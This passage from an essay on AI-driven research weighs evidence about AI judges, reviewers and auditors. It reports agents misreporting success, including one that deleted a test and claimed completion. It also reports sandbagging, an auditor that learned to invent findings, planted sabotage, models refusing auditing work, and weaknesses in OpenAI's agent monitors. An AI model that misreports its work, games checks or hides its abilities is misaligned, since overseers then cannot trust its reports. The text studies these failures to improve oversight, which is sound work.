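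### Judges that prefer their own answers

A model that reviews its own work has a further problem. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 620 questions that American doctors had asked in their practice. Each model answered every question, then ranked all eight answers to it without being told which model had written each one.

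A model might rank its own answer first because that answer is the best, so the researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges gave it. All eight models favoured their own answers, ranking them an average of 1.22 places higher than the other judges did (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). Even models whose answers the others ranked among the worst showed this bias. The bias was about half as large in longer conversations with simulated patients.

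*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that model judges still favoured their own outputs when they scored against a list of explicit requirements. This preference depended strongly on whether the judge recognised an output as its own.

The bias extends to models that resemble the judge. Goel's group had nine models mark written answers from 39 others without an answer key. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. A judge will mark a wrong answer as correct if it makes the same mistake itself. After the researchers adjusted for accuracy, all nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own.

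Hiding the author's name is therefore not enough. Blind tests exposed N-rays because the observers' reports depended on knowing how the apparatus was arranged, but a model can favour reasoning like its own without knowing who wrote the answer. This bias may involve no deception, just as a doctor may sincerely favour the diagnosis of a colleague who trained at the same hospital.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides some contrary evidence. Models judged selections instead of written text, so there was no writing style to recognise. Self-preference disappeared when the task was blind. When the researchers labelled the selections, judges gave higher scores to those labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another's, whether or not the labels were true. Hiding authorship therefore removes one source of bias.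 But Ansari's group found that revealing the models' names slightly reduced self-preference, so the effect of labels may depend on how researchers present them.

In Anthropic's August study, Opus 4.8 reviewed work done by copies of itself. The study could have tested for this kind of bias by having another company's model review the same methods.

### Willingness to disagree

Critics can correct an error only if they are willing to point it out. Sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user's beliefs, makes AI models less willing to do so. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) altered competition problems to ask for proofs of false statements. GPT-5 did best of the models tested, but it still went along with the false statement 29% of the time. Later models are much better at mathematics, so this figure may not apply to them.

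An AI reviewer can agree too readily with the agent it is checking, as well as with its user. METR used AI to investigate the agents behind the July incident at Hugging Face. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports METR's warning that GPT-5.6 Sol would "often uncritically adopt the perspective" of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR did not say how often this happened. A research agent's transcript is full of explanations of why its choices were reasonable, and a reviewer that accepts them will repeat the agent's honest mistakes.

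Seeing other reviewers' opinions may have a similar effect. Song describes an earlier pilot study in which one model played a series of roles in turn. The later reviewers could see the earlier ones' conclusions and only confirmed them. The test was small, and Song does not treat the result as established, but reviewers can avoid the problem with no extra work by writing their reports before they see anyone else's.

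Models can also be severe critics. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents revised their drafts through dozens of rounds of AI review. The AI reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the problems that the original papers' authors later found. Both authors firmly rejected the agents' work.

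The criticism did little good, because the agents mostly added caveats and kept the same unpromising approach. It is also unclear how well the reviewers could judge, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done equally well. The experiment needed a good paper as a control. The text-only referees in the community of 936 agents failed a similar test when they objected to most of the corrected drafts.

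Training a model to object more often can produce false objections. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small Claude model to question other models and uncover bad behaviour that the researchers had planted in them. When they rewarded it for concerning findings, it learned to invent them. They then changed the reward so that a judge compared two investigations of the same model, and they made half of the training targets harmless as negative controls. The trained auditor scored 99.6 out of 100 on avoiding false positives, and its audits were at least as good as those of Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model.

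A developer can therefore train a model to criticise without constantly raising false alarms, at least when the developer knows which examples are faulty. In real alignment research, nobody knows which assumptions are mistaken.

### Replication, records and controls

AI has clearly made it easier for researchers to repeat an analysis in many different ways. In a "many-analyst" study, separate teams use the same data to test the same hypothesis, and they regularly reach conflicting conclusions. These studies show how much a result depends on the analyst's choices, but they are slow to organise, and one involved 73 teams. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) replaces the teams with AI agents. Researchers can change only the model or its instructions and see how the conclusions change, which they could hardly do with people.

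*When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) reports an experiment in which 150 Claude agents looked for trends in the same New York Stock Exchange trading records. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found it grew by 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found it shrank by 4.6%. Both can be true, because rising prices can increase the value of trades even as fewer shares are traded. A reader who saw only one of the studies would not know how much the answer depended on the choice of measure. For some hypotheses, a single choice explained as much as 95% of the variation between agents.

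An alignment team could now have AI agents run a hundred reasonable versions of an experiment before publishing one, at modest cost. Researchers studying the serotonin transporter gene didn't have this option. Each team chose one way to measure stress and depression, and readers rarely saw what results other measures would have given.

AI reviewers can also rerun a study and check its interpretation. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026), an OpenAI model chose and carried out five studies, and a Claude model reviewed each one. Each study came with a program that regenerated its numbers, and the reviewer received the data and code as well as the draft. The reviewer recomputed the numbers in all five drafts and found problems with their interpretation, which the research agent then fixed. This is encouraging because the agents in the community of 936 often had correct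 numbers but wrong conclusions. But there were only five studies, and nobody planted errors in them, so we do not know how many errors the reviewer missed.

Even a reviewer that uses the same model as the author can be useful. *Aligning Autoresearch* describes an experiment in which a Meta model built benchmarks and other copies of the model judged their quality. The judges found that one benchmark's supporting files revealed the answers, and that the agent had cited a textbook chapter but saved only a university's home page. Anyone who opened the files could see these faults, so the copies did not need a different point of view to find them. The paper also reports that current research agents are poor at locating metric gaming.

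Replication also depends on knowing what others have already tried. René Bekkers of the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam tested whether 15 AI literature-search tools could find 48 known replications of research on charitable giving, according to Torres's summary. The best tool found about a third of them, and all 15 together found only half. An agent that relied on these tools could easily build on a finding without learning that someone had failed to repeat it.

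Outsiders need records of how a result was produced, as well as the result itself. Agents can easily record everything they do, as they did in Anthropic's August study, where the system also froze each method's description before testing. But when *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 automated research systems, it found that the developers of 83% had released their code, while only 38% had released the logs or random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices) that others need to reproduce a run.

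Proof checkers in mathematics are the most reliable automated check, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim. Torres gives an example from November 2026, when OpenAI published a result on how quickly a computer can multiply large tables of numbers. The paper's theorem covers methods that use division, but the machine-checked proof covers only methods without division. Comparing the two statements is far easier than checking the proof by hand. Alignment researchers, however, have no formal statement of honesty to compare with a test.

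### What people have time to read

People have to read the work, or at least decide which parts to trust, but AI produces far more than they can read. METR's investigation involved about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and 1.2 million fragments of files. Its small team delegated much of the analysis to AI agents and spent roughly $400,000 on them. METR said that the agents may have made errors it had not caught, and that the agents' biases had probably influenced its own impressions. The second problem is a form of automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it enough.

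Human review was already under strain. Kirgis and colleagues note that submissions to machine learning conferences have grown so fast that inexperienced reviewers often judge work outside their field. In the NeurIPS experiment that Leike cited, one committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. AI-written papers add to reviewers' workload. They also make it easier to submit many papers and mention only the ones that are accepted. This kind of selective publication misled researchers on the transporter gene.

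AI auditors could reduce human reviewers' work by pointing them to likely problems. Hall and Thompson tested several models on transcripts that people had labelled for misbehaviour. When set to wrongly flag 5% of the transcripts without misbehaviour, the best auditors caught nearly all cases of reward hacking. They also caught around 80% of cases in which a model had hidden its abilities, though in most of these, researchers had instructed the model to do so.

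When real problems are rare, even a 5% false alarm rate can leave reviewers with mostly false alarms. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found that the agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2%. In one session, an agent deleted a test it could not convert, then reported that it had converted the set. Suppose an auditor examines 10,000 sessions, 200 of which contain such a problem. If it catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,800, it will raise 180 correct alarms and 490 false ones. People will have 670 sessions to read, and almost three-quarters of them will be false alarms.

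A second auditor with the same error rates could reduce the reading if its mistakes were independent of the first's. People who read only the sessions that both flagged would see about 162 real problems and 25 false alarms. If both auditors made the same mistakes, people would still have to read all 670 sessions. The human time that AI auditors can save therefore also depends on how similar the models are.

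Hall and Thompson conclude that these auditors are not yet suitable when people need to catch nearly every problem, but are very useful for estimating how common a problem is. In the example, the auditor flags 6.7% of sessions. Someone who knows that it catches 90% of problem sessions and wrongly flags 5% of innocent ones can calculate the true rate as (6.7% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 2%. But a small mistake in those error rates would distort the estimate. If the auditor wrongly flagged 6% of innocent sessions, the true rate would be about 0.8%.

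People do not necessarily do better when they read everything themselves. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that human auditors with AI help could not reliably tell flawed studies from sound ones, and that the best models working alone probably did somewhat better. A researcher had planted those flaws, so honest errors might be easier or harder to find.

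### Whether AI narrows the range of approaches

A field is more likely to discover a shared mistake if some of its members work differently. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million natural science papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others and received almost five times as many citations. But AI-assisted research covered a 4.6% narrower range of topics.

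The narrowing is small, and the study mostly covers years before research agents existed. Scientists who adopt AI may also choose topics with plenty of data, and might have chosen them without AI. The result is a reason for concern about science as a whole, but it is weak evidence about teams of agents.

The experiment with stock market data is more direct. All 150 agents estimated trends with the same standard statistical method. None used an approach based on relative changes, which 58% of the human teams that had studied similar questions chose. The agents disagreed about details, so their results looked varied, but a flaw in their shared method would have affected every result. All the agents ran on Claude models, and models from other companies might have added some variety.

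Fujimura noticed similar repetition. The same OpenAI model proposed many of the same research questions in two development runs, although neither run had access to the other. Seven of the 15 candidates in the second run closely matched candidates from the first. Changing one or two sentences of the instructions changed the topics dramatically. People can therefore restore some variety quite easily, as Anthropic's researchers did in April by giving each agent a different starting point, but the variety then depends on what those people think of.

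Inventing a new kind of test is harder than varying an old one. The agents studied by Kirgis's group gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. When Meta's researchers let their agent design a benchmark alone, Claude Opus 5 scored 98%, so the benchmark could hardly distinguish a good model from a better one. On a benchmark about whether authors had answered a reviewer's criticism, a one-sentence instruction from a person lowered the score to 83.1%, and detailed directions lowered it to 65.9%. Each of these benchmarks had only ten tasks, and the researchers expect agents to improve, but for now human judgement about what to test makes a large difference.

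Several illusory findings lasted until someone thought of a test that could distinguish between two explanations. If AI agents make it easy to run many familiar experiments, a laboratory may put off looking for a new test of this kind.

### Who can check from outside

Outsiders can examine a company's unreleased models and internal research only if the company or the law allows it. OpenAI gave METR access to the agents' transcripts from the Hugging Face incident, including the reasoning the agents wrote before acting. METR still had to ask OpenAI several times for more computing capacity, and the limit eventually rose from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

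METR also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to help it understand what OpenAI's agents had done. If the model shared a blind spot with the agents, METR could have missed the same problems. A competitor's model might have reduced this risk, but a company may not want to share confidential logs with a competitor. An open-weight model would avoid that problem because auditors can run it on their own computers.

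Refusals can also limit an auditor's choice of models. Hall and Thompson wanted to test Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both models refused to assess the transcripts. The researchers thought different wording would probably have avoided the refusals, but they kept the original wording so they could compare their results with METR's.

Outside auditors can find faults that a company has missed. In October 2026, Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026) reported that METR and Redwood Research had identified weaknesses in the systems OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. OpenAI said it had fixed them, but the auditors had not verified the fixes.

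These examinations were voluntary. An Illinois law signed in July 2026, SB 315, will require large frontier AI developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require such audits.

A yearly audit may come too late for some decisions, since a company can train a model and use it for internal research within months. The audit's value will also depend on what the auditors can see and publish, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment showed. An auditor could confirm that a company followed its safety procedures without checking whether the company's tests measure the right thing.

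### A verdict on each check

The verdicts below compare research that relies heavily on AI with the human research it would replace. "Unknown" means the evidence is mixed or nobody has made a fair comparison.

| Check | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judgement | Weakened | Models often share errors, and more accurate models share more of them. Two reviews by different models overlap almost as much as two by the same model. |
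| Blind tests | Preserved | Hiding labels removes one bias, but all eight judges in Ansari's study preferred their own answers without knowing who had written them. |
| Willingness to disagree | Unknown | Models sometimes accept false premises or an author's point of view, but AI reviewers never accepted the two poor papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. |
| Repeating and varying an analysis | Strengthened | Agents can rerun studies cheaply, and 150 of them revealed how much a result depended on one choice. |
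| Negative controls | Strengthened | Controls are cheap to run, and harmless targets kept a trained auditor's false alarms low. Someone still has to think of the right control. |
| Fixed plans and full records | Preserved | Agents can log every attempt, but only 38% of 24 research systems came with the logs or seeds needed to reproduce a run. |
| Careful human reading | Weakened | People cannot read all the output, and most of an AI auditor's alarms can be false when problems are rare. |
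| Variety of approaches | Weakened | None of the 150 agents used an approach that 58% of human teams had chosen. |
| Inventing a test that separates two explanations | Unknown | Agents did poorly in two case studies and built better benchmarks with human direction, but the experiments were small. |
| Outside access | Unknown | METR and Redwood have examined OpenAI's systems with its cooperation. Compulsory audits in Illinois do not begin until 2028. |
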